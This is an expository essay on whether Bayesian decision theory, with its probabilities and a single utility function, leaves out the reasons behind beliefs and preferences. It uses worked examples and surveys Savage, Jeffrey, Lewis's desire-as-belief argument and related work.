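# Reasons in Bayesian decision theory: what probabilities and a single utility function leave out

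## Probabilities, utilities, preferences and reasons

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how a rational agent believes, wants and chooses when the results of a choice are uncertain. It describes the agent with two sets of numbers. Probabilities measure how confident the agent is that various things are true, and utilities measure how good or bad the agent considers each possible outcome. On this view, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility and updates its probabilities by a fixed rule when it gets new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats maximizing expected utility as the orthodox position on how people ought to decide.

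Critics of the theory point out that people have reasons for what they believe and prefer, can often state them, and are criticised when the reasons are bad. Yet Dietrich and List (2013) write in *A reason-based theory of rational choice* that reasons "are largely absent from modern rational choice theory", another name for decision theory. Critics also complain that a single utility function conceals the separate goals behind it. How serious either complaint is depends on what probabilities, utilities and preferences are supposed to be.

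### A choice between two jobs

Suppose an engineer has two offers. One is a safe job at an established firm, to which she gives a utility of 0.6. The other is a job at a start-up. If the start-up succeeds, her utility is 1; if it fails, her utility is 0.3, since she will at least have learned something. She thinks success and failure equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.5. To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results:

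- Start-up: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65
- Safe job: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

The start-up has the higher expected utility, so the theory requires her to prefer it. A preference, in this sense, is a comparative attitude that ranks one alternative at least as high as another.

There is a standard way to measure these utilities, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later developed. We first fix two points on the scale, for example 0 for having no job and 1 for the successful start-up. We then offer the engineer an imaginary lottery between those two outcomes and vary the odds until she is indifferent between the lottery and the safe job. If that happens when the lottery gives her a 0.6 chance of the successful start-up and a 0.4 chance of unemployment, the safe job has a utility of 0.6.

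The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we multiply every utility by 4 and add 1, the start-up's expected utility becomes 3.6 and the safe job's becomes 3.4, but the ranking stays the same. For the same reason, the numbers don't measure how good anything is in absolute terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can have all the same preferences, including preferences over lotteries, even if one considers the best option a dream come true and the other considers it only the least bad one available.

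The engineer's choice is also rather sensitive to her probabilities. The start-up has the higher expected utility only if its chance of success is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. At 0.4 its expected utility is 0.58, and she should take the safe job. So it matters a good deal whether 0.5 is a sensible figure, but the calculation doesn't show why she uses it. She may have studied what happened to forty similar firms, or she may have liked the founder's handshake. The calculation also doesn't show why the safe job is worth 0.6 to her, which could be because of the pension, the short commute, or a wish to please her father.

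### From preferences to numbers

Decision theorists explain where the probabilities and utilities come from by appealing to preferences rather than reasons. They prove representation theorems, which show that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, can be described as maximizing expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem of 1944 concerns lotteries with known probabilities, such as a bet on a fair coin. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete (she can compare any two lotteries) and transitive (if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C). They also assume continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is as good as B. Their last axiom is independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery that gives a certain chance of A, and C otherwise,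 to one that gives the same chance of B, and C otherwise. From these assumptions they derive a utility function that ranks every lottery by its expected utility and is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The theorem does not help with the engineer's 0.5, because it takes probabilities as given.

Leonard Savage removed that restriction in 1954. *Decision Theory*, a handbook chapter by Buchak, illustrates his approach with a cook who must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing whether the egg is rotten. Savage distinguishes states of the world (the egg is good, the egg is rotten), outcomes (a six-egg omelette, a ruined one) and acts, which assign an outcome to each state. His main axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that an agent comparing two acts ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. Another axiom requires her to rank outcomes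 the same way whichever state obtains. He then infers beliefs from preferences among bets. If the engineer would rather stake a prize on the start-up's success than on its failure, she must think success more likely. Savage derives both a utility function and a single probability function from preferences that satisfy all his axioms.

The drawback is that the agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The proof requires the agent to rank this act even though nobody could perform it.

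Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids such acts. Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, which are things that can be true or false, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. How desirable a proposition is depends on the different ways in which it could be true:

desirability of A = the sum, over each way S in which A could be true, of P(S given A) × desirability of (A and S)

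Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that goes with this formula. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, it requires an averaging axiom, which says that if two propositions cannot both be true, "one or the other" must rank between them, or level with them if they are equally good. It also requires a technical axiom called impartiality, which Jeffrey wrote "is there because we need it". Bolker's result is weaker than Savage's because two different probability functions can fit the same preferences, and can even disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

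All three proofs start with preferences, such as the engineer's, and derive numbers from them. The mathematics is the same whatever led her to those preferences. Whether satisfying the axioms would justify her attitudes is a separate question.

### Changing one's mind

The theorems describe an agent at a single moment. To cover how her probabilities should change over time, Bayesians add a rule called conditionalization. When an agent learns evidence E and nothing else, her new probability for a hypothesis H should equal her old probability for H given E. That is the old probability of H and E together divided by the old probability of E.

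Suppose the engineer hears that the start-up's founder has resigned. She had put the chance of a resignation at 0.2 if the firm was going to succeed and at 0.6 if it was going to fail. Her old probability of both success and a resignation was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and her old probability of a resignation was 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Her new probability of success is therefore 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The start-up's expected utility falls to 0.475, so she should now prefer the safe job.

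This looks like a case of having a reason. The resignation counts against the start-up's success, and the rule determines by how much. But the result depends on the figures 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, which come from her prior, the probability function she had before the news, and conditionalization does not constrain the prior. The news also does not change the utilities of the outcomes. A successful start-up is still worth 1 to her and the safe job 0.6. Dietrich and List describe this as the standard picture, in which news can change an agent's preferences among uncertain prospects, while her preferences over fully described outcomes stay fixed and outside rational scrutiny.

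### Does utility explain a preference or sum it up?

Decision theorists have long disagreed about what a utility of 0.6 is. On the mentalistic reading, it measures something real in the engineer's mind, such as the strength of a desire, which helps explain why she prefers one thing to another. On the behaviouristic reading, it is a convenient summary of her preferences, which are themselves patterns in what she chooses or would choose. Okasha (2015) says in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers mostly hold the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one.

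Mentalists have a good argument from the practice of other sciences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare beliefs and preferences to electrons, which nobody observes directly but which physicists infer exist because theories that include them explain what people do observe. Archaeologists likewise infer how a society lived from the pots they dig up. In the same way, choices can be evidence for preferences without being all that preferences are. This defence concerns economics as a science that explains behaviour. Okasha agrees that mentalism serves better for description, but argues that the behaviouristic reading is indispensable when the theory is used to prescribe how people ought to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, goes further in the economists' direction, holding that even those who want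 to explain choices in terms of everyday beliefs and desires should read the preferences in decision models behaviourally.

Buchak separates the question of whether preferences define utility or merely reveal it from the question of whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real. This leaves room for intermediate positions. For example, a functionalist can hold that utility is a real mental state and that its role in producing preferences is part of what makes it the state it is. The debate extends to probabilities and is still going on. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a set of conference slides by Elliott (2026), contrasts "constructivists", who treat probabilities as devices for describing a coherent pattern of preferences, with "realists", who treat them as part of what causes the preferences.

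The choice of reading affects the complaint about reasons. If the 0.6 only summarizes the engineer's preferences, she cannot cite it as her reason for them, because she would be saying that she prefers the job because she prefers it. Bradley (2014) says in *Decision Theory* that a utility function describes preferences numerically and neither explains nor justifies them. He adds that if preferences are nothing more than dispositions to choose, citing them cannot explain or justify a choice either. On the mentalistic reading, the 0.6 can partly explain her preferences, because a strong desire can cause a preference. One can still ask why she has a desire of that strength, and whether she ought to.

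### What a reason is

A reason is a consideration that counts for or against an attitude or an act. Dietrich and List, in their 2013 paper, treat reasons as propositions that may be true of an option, and their examples include "coffee is available there" and "this driving is dangerous". Someone who goes to a café because she craves coffee has a *motivating reason*, because the availability of coffee in fact shapes her preference. A man who likes to drive recklessly has a *normative reason* to give up that preference, which is that his driving endangers himself and others. This danger bears on what he ought to prefer even if it does not move him. A single consideration is often both, as when the danger makes a driver slow down.

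Reasons for belief also differ from reasons for preference. The start-up has enough cash for two years, which is evidence that it will survive and so a reason for the engineer to consider its survival more probable. The work would be interesting, which is a reason to want the job. Her wanting the firm to succeed is not evidence that it will. Some facts are reasons of both kinds. For example, a gifted founder makes the firm more likely to succeed and more attractive to work in. But a person can settle every question of fact and still not know what to prefer. Bradley imagines someone who knows all the specifications of the latest Porsche and Ferrari and is still unsure whether speed matters more than safety or comfort.

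Dietrich and List similarly distinguish two kinds of deliberation. Information-based deliberation changes an agent's beliefs, and through them her preferences among uncertain prospects. Reason-based deliberation changes which considerations motivate her, and so her preferences over the outcomes themselves. Their example is a businessman who survives a plane crash and comes to prefer a life of charity to one of making money. They think it unlikely that he has merely acquired information. A Bayesian could reply that he has, since he may have learned what each kind of life would be like, and their description does not rule this out.

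The pension is a reason to take the safe job even if the engineer is right to turn that job down. Philosophers call such a reason *pro tanto*, meaning that it has some weight and remains a reason even when others outweigh it. A utility of 0.6 is an overall rating of the safe job that combines the pension, the commute and the dull work, and their separate weights cannot be recovered from it.

Dietrich and List's main illustration is a policy maker who must choose between invading an oil-producing country and investing in renewable resources. He cares only about which policy keeps cheap oil flowing at current levels, so he favours the invasion. If he also came to care about whether a policy leads to war, his preference might change. He may know in the abstract that the invasion means war, yet not be moved because he does not grasp what a war involves. Cheap oil explains his preference but does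 not justify it, since, as Dietrich and List remark, it is hard to think of any mainstream theory of just war that would permit an invasion on those grounds. He might later defend himself by citing a better consideration, but if it played no part in his thinking, it would be a rationalization and not his reason.

The policy maker need not violate any axiom. He can rank his options completely and transitively, maximize expected utility, and conditionalize on every intelligence report. This need not trouble Bayesians, since many of them intend the theory as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Dietrich and List hold that a theory that leaves these questions aside is at best incomplete, even as an account of rational choice.

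## Coherence and justification

The complaint that Bayesian decision theory leaves out reasons rests on five premises:

1. Probabilities, utilities and preferences can be better or worse justified.
2. What justifies them is reasons.
3. Bayesian decision theory contains only these attitudes and constraints on how they fit together.
4. Two agents can have the same probabilities and utilities for different reasons.
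5. That difference matters when people criticise an attitude, revise it, or try to settle a disagreement.

Anyone who accepts all five premises must conclude that an agent can meet every demand of the theory and still hold attitudes that deserve criticism. The policy maker who favours an invasion for the sake of cheap oil would be an example. Bayesians have answers to most of the premises, and some of these answers are good enough to limit what the argument can establish.

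### Can a desire be mistaken?

Hardly anyone denies that beliefs can be unjustified. If a man gives a horse a 0.9 chance of winning because it shares his birthday, he has made a mistake, however well that number fits his other probabilities. Whether desires can be unjustified is more controversial. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, people can reason about how to get what they want, but what they want for its own sake is not open to rational criticism. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, attributes a view like this to many decision theorists. He quotes the economist Maurice Allais, who wrote in 1979 that consistency is the only test of whether ends are rational and that "Ends are completely arbitrary."

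However, the Humean view exempts only basic desires from criticism. Suppose a tenant wants a certain flat because she thinks it is quiet, but it is above a nightclub. A Humean can call her preference for the flat badly founded, because she wanted the flat for the sake of quiet, but cannot criticize her desire for quiet itself. People can also be wrong about which of their desires are basic. The tenant may think she wants quiet for its own sake, then realize after a month with good earplugs that she only wanted to sleep.

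In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood mentions a blunter objection to the Humeans, asking why we shouldn't sometimes resist our preferences if we are able to. A Humean could answer that people resist one preference only when they have another that opposes it. Neither side has a decisive argument, and the dispute depends partly on whether a belief that something is good can be a reason for wanting it. So probabilities can be better or worse justified, as can preferences that rest on other preferences, but whether basic desires can be remains open to dispute.

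### Can coherence do the justifying?

A Bayesian might agree that attitudes need justification and say that coherence provides it. The usual argument is that incoherence leaves agents worse off. For example, an agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay a small sum for each of a series of trades and end up with what she had at the start, minus the money. Her plan is a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other plan was certain to leave her better off.

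DiGiovanni and Clifton, two AI safety researchers writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, agree that dominated strategies are bad. They also accept that an agent is disposed to play one if nobody could model her behaviour as that of a Bayesian with some prior and some utility function. But they don't think she therefore has to calculate with probabilities and utilities, or that she should have any particular prior. She could instead have imprecise probabilities, such as a chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6. If she then followed a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which lets her adopt any plan that is permissible given that range, she would still be immune to sure losses. An observer could afterwards find a precise prior that fits her choices, but it might have nothing to do with what she consciously believes.

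Coherence alone rules out little. Someone who is certain that the moon landings were faked, and that all the evidence to the contrary was forged, can have coherent probabilities.

DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that a good track record does not supply the missing justification either. A rule of thumb's past success supports using it again only if similar mechanisms are still at work. "Go with your gut" may be good advice about people's characters but bad advice about the stock market. A belief about the mechanisms also needs support, and if that support is always another track record, the justification never ends. They conclude that beliefs and decisions must rest on principles that people accept for their own sake. One of their examples is Occam's razor, which gives less weight to hypotheses that posit more entities or more complex laws. They do not claim that such principles are objectively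 correct, and they concede that in some sense anything may go. But if Occam's razor is right, a hypothesis's simplicity counts in its favour and so is a reason to believe it. Bayesians can accept this quite easily if they treat coherence as necessary but not sufficient for justified attitudes.

### Expected utility as a reason

Critics say that the theory contains only attitudes and constraints on how they fit together. Bayesians can reply that it also contains reasons. For example, the engineer can say that she prefers the start-up to the safe job because the start-up has the higher expected utility. But this can be a reason only if her utilities do more than summarize her preferences.

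In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue that representation theorems, which derive utilities from preferences, don't show that an agent actually maximizes expected utility. The theorems prove only that we can represent an agent with suitable preferences as doing so. We can also represent a bank machine as a human teller, although it isn't one.

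In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now very much wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain action would endanger her, yet he prefers the action that keeps her safe. Because the theorem starts from his preferences, it still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities. Anyone who cited those numbers to explain why he protects Adler would be describing a state of mind he no longer has.

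One could object that such a mind is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection adds an assumption to the theorem, that the numbers it assigns are the agent's real degrees of belief and desire. If the assumption is an empirical claim about people, there is a lot of evidence against it. Many of us would drive across town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. Psychologists have found systematic violations of expected utility theory in experiments, though Meacham and Weisberg note that the theory still has defenders as a description of behaviour. If the claim covers only agents who satisfy the axioms perfectly, there is no evidence for it, because no one has observed such an agent.

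The alternative is to make the assumption true by defining "utility" as whatever number the theorem assigns. Utility is then, in Meacham and Weisberg's words, "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". Everyone who satisfies the axioms automatically maximizes expected utility, so there is no point in telling them that they ought to. The engineer also loses her answer, because her utilities again only summarize her preferences.

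Degrees of belief raise a similar problem. Replacing each of an agent's probabilities *p*, other than 1, with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2 gives numbers that are not probabilities but rank propositions in the same order. For example, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.75 becomes 2. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that an agent with non-probabilistic degrees of belief could have exactly the same preferences as a Bayesian if she combined those degrees of belief with her utilities by a different rule. Elliott asks whether describing an agent this way attributes a different psychology to her or only uses another notation for the same one.

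In another example from Meacham and Weisberg, Jones attaches the highest expected utility to drinking a glass of old single malt, but he prefers to pour it down the sink, and does. If his preferences match those of some possible maximizer with puritanical tastes, he has violated none of the axioms. Yet what he wants gives him no reason to pour the whisky away. The axioms don't rule out this mismatch between his desires and his preferences, because they apply only to his preferences.

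Meacham and Weisberg want to keep expected utility. They propose to treat degrees of belief and utility as refinements of the everyday notions of confidence and desire, and to leave it to psychologists to test how well these notions work. They would defend the rule of maximizing expected utility the way people defend ethical principles, by considering its advantages and drawbacks and comparing it with our judgments about cases. An economist who uses utility only to summarize choices can ignore most of their argument, since she does not claim that utilities are desires.

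Wedgwood raises a problem for those who take preferences to be real mental states. His opponents are "neo-Humeans", who define rational choice as maximizing expected utility and treat utility as a measure of how strongly the agent prefers things. He asks which mental state a preference is supposed to be, and considers three answers:

- **Liking one thing more than another.** Likings conflict, even in rational people. We may like a man's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, and these feelings do not add up to a single ranking.
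- **Choosing one thing over another.** Imagine someone who cannot rank a career in the army against a career in the church, so that either is an eligible choice. Now add an army career with $500 more pay. This rules out the original army career but not the church, so she now puts the church above the original army career, as she did not before. If each option had a fixed utility, adding a third could not change how the first two compare.
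- **Judging one thing better than another.** Someone may be slightly more confident than not that A is better than B, while being certain that A is at most a little better and that B, if A is not better, is far better. She should choose B, so her preference cannot simply be the judgment that she thinks more likely to be true.

One way to repair the third answer is to say that preferring A means expecting more goodness from it. If an agent thinks an option is equally likely to be good to degree 0 or to degree 10, its expected goodness is 5. Preferences of this kind automatically satisfy the coherence axioms if the agent's degrees of belief are coherent. But expected goodness then guides the agent's choices, and Wedgwood concludes that preference and utility have no further role.

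This is a strong argument if the list is complete. Daniel Hausman thinks that decision theorists should understand preferences as total comparative evaluations, which take in everything the agent considers relevant. Wedgwood replies that Hausman never makes clear how these differ from judgments of value. This is a fair challenge, but it does not show that no such attitude exists, and a Humean who believes in it can keep utility.

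The Bayesian reply is strongest when utilities come before preferences, as in Easwaran's (2014) *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. Easwaran starts with an agent's probabilities and her ranking of outcomes, and derives what she ought to prefer. His basic rule, dominance, is that she ought to prefer one act to another if it has a better outcome in every state of the world. He then adds rules about when she ought to be indifferent. According to the rule for trade-offs, two acts are equally good if the states in which the first does better are together as probable as the states in which the second does better, and the differences between their outcomes are all the same size.

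To apply this to the engineer's choice, imagine a third job that would be worth 0.65 to her whether or not the start-up succeeds. The start-up is worth 1 to her if it succeeds and 0.3 if it fails, so it is better than this job by 0.35 in the first case and worse by 0.35 in the second. Since the two cases are equally likely, she should be indifferent between the start-up and the imaginary job by the trade-off rule. She should prefer the imaginary job to the safe job by dominance, because it is worth more in both cases, 0.65 against 0.6. She should therefore prefer the start-up to the safe job. Expected utility theory recommends the same choice, but Easwaran reaches this result without assuming the expected utility rule. He needs only the claim that certain norms would apply to the engineer's preferences about the imaginary job if she had them, not that she already does.

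Easwaran says he lacks a sufficient argument for rejecting the orthodox approach. Still, his version gives Bayesians what they wanted from this reply, because it explains the engineer's preference for the start-up by her other attitudes. Easwaran takes her ranking of outcomes as given. If the safe job is worth 0.6 to her because she wants to please her father, neither dominance nor the trade-off rule bears on whether that is a good reason. So the claim that the theory contains only attitudes and constraints needs qualifying. On a realistic reading of utility, the theory can supply reasons for derived preferences, but not for the basic utilities they are derived from.

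### Two tenants and a fourth flat

Nora and Felix work at the same office, and each is looking for a flat. They have seen three:

| Flat | Noise | Walk to work | Nora's utility | Felix's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | Silent | 5 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Park Road | Some traffic | 20 minutes | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Station Square | Loud | 50 minutes | 0 | 0 |

Nora cares only about quiet and Felix only about the distance to work, but they assign the same utility to each flat. They therefore have the same preferences among the flats and among all lotteries over them. If we knew only these utilities, we could not tell which of them wanted quiet.

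A Bayesian will ask about a fourth flat that is loud but five minutes from work. Nora assigns it a utility of 0 and Felix assigns it 1. On this reply, the two never had the same utility function. They seemed to because the quietest of the three flats was also the nearest, and the loudest was also the farthest. If we describe outcomes by noise and distance separately, there are nine combinations, and Nora and Felix disagree about six of them. Easwaran states the principle behind the reply: if an agent prefers one way of getting an outcome to another, the theorist has not distinguished the outcomes finely enough.

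This is the best of the Bayesian replies. It shows that a difference in reasons will often appear as a difference in preferences if we look at enough cases. The difficulty is knowing when we have looked at enough. Suppose a third tenant agrees with Nora about all nine combinations, but he wants quiet so that he can sleep, while she wants it so that she can record music. To distinguish them by their preferences, we need to include a flat with a silent bedroom and a loud living room. Another pair of tenants will require another distinction, and twenty features with only two values each give more than a million kinds of flat.

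Leonard Savage was aware of this difficulty and distinguished the *grand world*, in which the agent's description of her situation includes everything she could care about, from the *small worlds* in which people actually make decisions. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, quotes Savage's remark that applying his theory to the grand world would be "utterly ridiculous", because we cannot even plan a picnic that way. Kim also argues that people cannot have preferences about things they cannot grasp, and that complete descriptions of outcomes are too complex for them to grasp. Demanding coherent preferences over such outcomes is like demanding that someone consistently rank sounds pitched too high for her to hear. Wedgwood makes a similar point about the standard theorems, which involve preferences over infinitely many prospects and so may require more than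 a finite mind can manage.

A Bayesian, however, needs only a description that includes everything relevant, not a complete one. Kim makes this precise by counting a description as detailed enough if the agent's rational preferences would stay the same however much detail she added. The table of three flats fails this test because, if we add the possibility that a nightclub will open beside Mill Street, Nora may change her ranking while Felix keeps his. But it is hard to see how anyone could choose the right details to add without already knowing what Nora and Felix care about. We think of the nightclub because we know Nora wants quiet. Kim himself concludes that people cannot have a rational standard of evaluation that covers everything they could care about.

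Another problem is that Nora may never have thought about the loud flat near work. If she still gives it a utility of 0, something about her must make that true, and the natural candidate is that she wants quiet. In that case her reason explains her utility for that flat, and the utility is only evidence of the reason. The fine-grained reply can distinguish Nora from Felix, but it does so by tracing the effects of their reasons.

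Even the finest description may miss some differences. Two people might have exactly the same utilities for every possible flat and both want quiet for its own sake, one after living in many places and thinking about it, the other because a hypnotist instilled the desire. A Humean will say that neither desire is better justified, which brings back the dispute about basic desires. The fine-grained reply therefore does not refute the claim that agents with the same utilities can have different reasons. It does weaken the claim, because most everyday examples, including the one about the flats, depend on leaving some outcomes out of the description.

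### Dividing the labour

Nora and Felix both want the Mill Street flat, but for different reasons, so a friend who hopes to talk them out of it will have to tell them different things. News that a bar is opening next door should worry Nora, who wants quiet, and news that the office is moving should worry Felix, who wants to live near work. Reasons also help when the two disagree. Suppose they decide to share, and the only flat left is the loud one near work. Learning that one of them gives it a utility of 0 and the other 1 does not help them much. If Nora explains that she wants quiet for recording, Felix might offer her the back room and put up some soundproofing.

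Revising one's own preferences can also require reasons. Kim describes a 1999 study by Fischer and colleagues in which college students compared two job offers. One job paid $31,500 with 15 days of vacation, and the other paid $36,500 with 5 days. When asked to choose, most students picked the second job. The researchers later asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of vacation as good as the first job. Most students named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job. A student who notices the conflict has to give up one of the two preferences, and the axioms will be satisfied whichever she gives up. To decide, she has to think about how much ten more days of vacation matter to her, and why. Kim takes such experiments as evidence that people often construct their preferences for the problem in front of them. He concludes that coherence cannot be the whole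 of rationality, even when the question is only how to pursue one's goals.

This is not a problem for Bayesians who intend the theory only as a minimal account of rationality. Logicians do not tell us which premises are true, and we don't usually consider that a flaw in logic. On this view, decision theorists work out how probabilities, utilities and preferences should fit together, and others can work out which ones to have. Kim calls someone a "Practical Bayesian" who applies the theory only within a decision problem that the agent has already described, and who leaves open how she should describe it.

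This is a reasonable way to understand the theory, but those who adopt it concede most of the argument. They accept that reasons matter for criticism and revision, and say only that another theory should account for them. Allais, for example, could not give this response, because he held that consistency is the only test of ends, which leaves nothing about ends for another theory to assess.

The division matters when people build things on the theory. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize the common assumption that an AI system is aligned with human values if it maximizes the satisfaction of human preferences. Several standard training methods infer a single reward or utility function from people's choices or comparisons. A system that saw only Nora's and Felix's choices among the three flats could not tell which of them to send to the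 loud flat near work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that expected utility theory neither explains how reasons shape preferences nor settles which preferences are acceptable. They propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards. They acknowledge that their arguments are brief because the paper covers so much ground. Their proposal also still needs justification, since the negotiators will need reasons for preferring some standards to others.

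The labour probably also doesn't divide as neatly as Bayesians suggest. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the certain option was described as the loss of 400 lives, most preferred the gamble. These preferences look incoherent, because 200 saved and 400 lost are the same outcome. But a person who insisted that the outcomes were different would have no inconsistency to correct. The same move would excuse circular preferences, if we counted "Mill Street when the alternative is Park Road" as a different outcome from "Mill Street when the alternative is Station Square". Wedgwood points out that distinguishing outcomes in this way would also undermine the standard theorems, whose proofs require the same outcome to appear in many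 different lotteries.

Bayesians need a rule for when two outcomes count as different. John Broome proposed that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. In a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) reports Bermúdez's objection that we cannot apply this rule until we know which preferences are rational, which is what we wanted the theory to help us find out. If Broome's rule is right, someone has to decide which differences between outcomes give people reasons before anyone can check whether their preferences are coherent.

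## Can a belief that something is good be the reason for wanting it?

Suppose a resident wants the council to build a bypass, and her reason is that she believes it would be good. If a belief like this can be a reason for a desire, Bayesians could easily bring reasons for utilities into their theory, because they already measure how strongly people believe things. They would only have to add that a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she is confident that it is good. If the resident is 0.7 confident that the bypass would be good, its desirability for her is 0.7. Any evidence about the merits of the bypass would then also bear on how much she should want it.

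Lewis (1988), in *Desire as belief*, gave this proposal an exact form in order to refute it. David Lewis was defending a Humean view of motivation, on which only desires move people to act and beliefs just direct them to what they already want. His anti-Humean opponents think that some beliefs about what is good bring desires with them. He offered them this equation:

desirability of A = probability that A is good

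He meant it to hold for every proposition A and every rational agent, and to keep holding whatever the agent learns. He took desirability from Jeffrey's theory, but scaled it to run from 0 to 1, as probabilities do.

The equation concerns only rational agents, so someone who believes that exercise is good but doesn't want to exercise is not a counterexample. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, add that Humeans can accept the equation too. Humeans can read "A is good" as "A would satisfy my considered desires", and may well think that a rational person's desires match her beliefs about what would satisfy them. So if Lewis's refutation works, it is a problem for these Humeans too.

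### Why the equation breaks down

Lewis's original proof was rather complicated, and Lewis (1996), in *Desire as belief II*, replaced it with a simpler one. Besides the equation, it uses conditionalization and an assumption that Bradley and Stefánsson call Invariance: learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. The argument has four steps:

1. Before the agent learns anything new, the desirability of A equals her probability that A is good.
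2. If she learns A, the equation still holds, so the desirability of A equals her new probability that A is good. By conditionalization, this is her old probability that A is good, given A.
3. By Invariance, the desirability of A is the same before and after.
4. Her old probability that A is good therefore equals her old probability that A is good, given A. In other words, A and "A is good" are independent, and neither is evidence for or against the other.

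An agent can easily satisfy this condition at a single moment. Suppose the resident gives a probability of 0.5 to the council's building the bypass and 0.5 to the bypass's being good, and treats the two as independent. A reliable friend then tells her that this council never turns down a bad scheme. So either the council will build the bypass or the bypass would be good, or both. This rules out one of four possibilities, and the other three remain equally likely:

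| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her probability that the bypass would be good has risen to 2/3, so its desirability, by the equation, is now 2/3. But her probability that it would be good, given that the council builds it, is still 1/2, because the two cases in which the council builds it are still equally likely. If she then learned that the council was going to build it, its desirability would fall to 1/2, contrary to Invariance.

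The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Learning that at least one of A and "A is good" is true never changes the probability that A is good given A, but it raises the probability that A is good, except in trivial cases where the agent is already certain of too much. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) points out that weakening the equation to require only that desirability and probability be nearly equal, or proportional, doesn't help. For example, if the resident had learned instead that the bypass would not be both built and good, her probability that it would be good would be 1/3, but her probability that it would be good given that the council builds it would be 0.

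### Matching desires to conditional beliefs

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replied by making the belief conditional:

desirability of A = probability that A is good, given A

This quantity cannot change when the agent learns A, because it is already conditional on A. In the example, the desirability of the bypass is 1/2 before the friend speaks and stays at 1/2 afterwards, including if the council then approves it. Price keeps Invariance and conditionalization, but gives up the claim that the strength of a desire equals the agent's unconditional degree of belief that its object is good.

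The drawback is that the resident now thinks the bypass would probably be good, yet wants it only to degree 1/2. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome news of the bypass's approval would be, since approval by this council is a bad sign. It makes less sense if she is deciding whether to build the road herself, because building it wouldn't make it worse. Causal decision theorists, who evaluate an act by what it would cause rather than by what it is evidence for, would say the relevant figure is 2/3. Graham Oddie and others have proposed causal versions of Lewis's equation. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that Lewis's proof fails against these versions, because Invariance doesn't hold for the kind of value causal decision theorists use.

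But they have another objection, which applies to any version on which things are simply good or not good. Suppose two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and may drown. We are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by Lewis's equation saving her has a desirability close to 1. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, but no probability can be close to 2. For saving both to be twice as desirable, our confidence that it would be good to save Ann could be no more than 0.5. With six friends in the water, it could be no more than 1/6.

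The zero of a utility scale is usually arbitrary, but Lewis's equation fixes it by giving a desirability of 0 to whatever is certainly not good, so "twice as desirable" has a meaning here. If letting both friends drown is certainly not good, and we are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither, then saving both is twice as desirable as saving Ann. It seems that a rational person could have that attitude. Price's version has the same problem, since we are just as confident that saving Ann would be good given that she is saved.

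### Degrees of goodness

The natural remedy is to let goodness come in degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things to the degree that she expects good from them:

desirability of A = the sum, over each degree of goodness, of that degree × P(the world is good to that degree, given A)

If saving Ann is good to degree 1 and saving both friends is good to degree 2, we can be almost certain of both facts and still want to save both friends twice as much as we want to save Ann. Broome gives up the idea that the probability of a single proposition, "A is good", determines how much a person should want A.

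Bradley and Stefánsson show that Broome's equation follows from Jeffrey's formula once we sort possible worlds by how good they are. Equally good worlds have the same desirability, so averaging the desirabilities of worlds is the same as averaging their degrees of goodness. A Bayesian who accepts Jeffrey's theory therefore has little reason to reject the equation.

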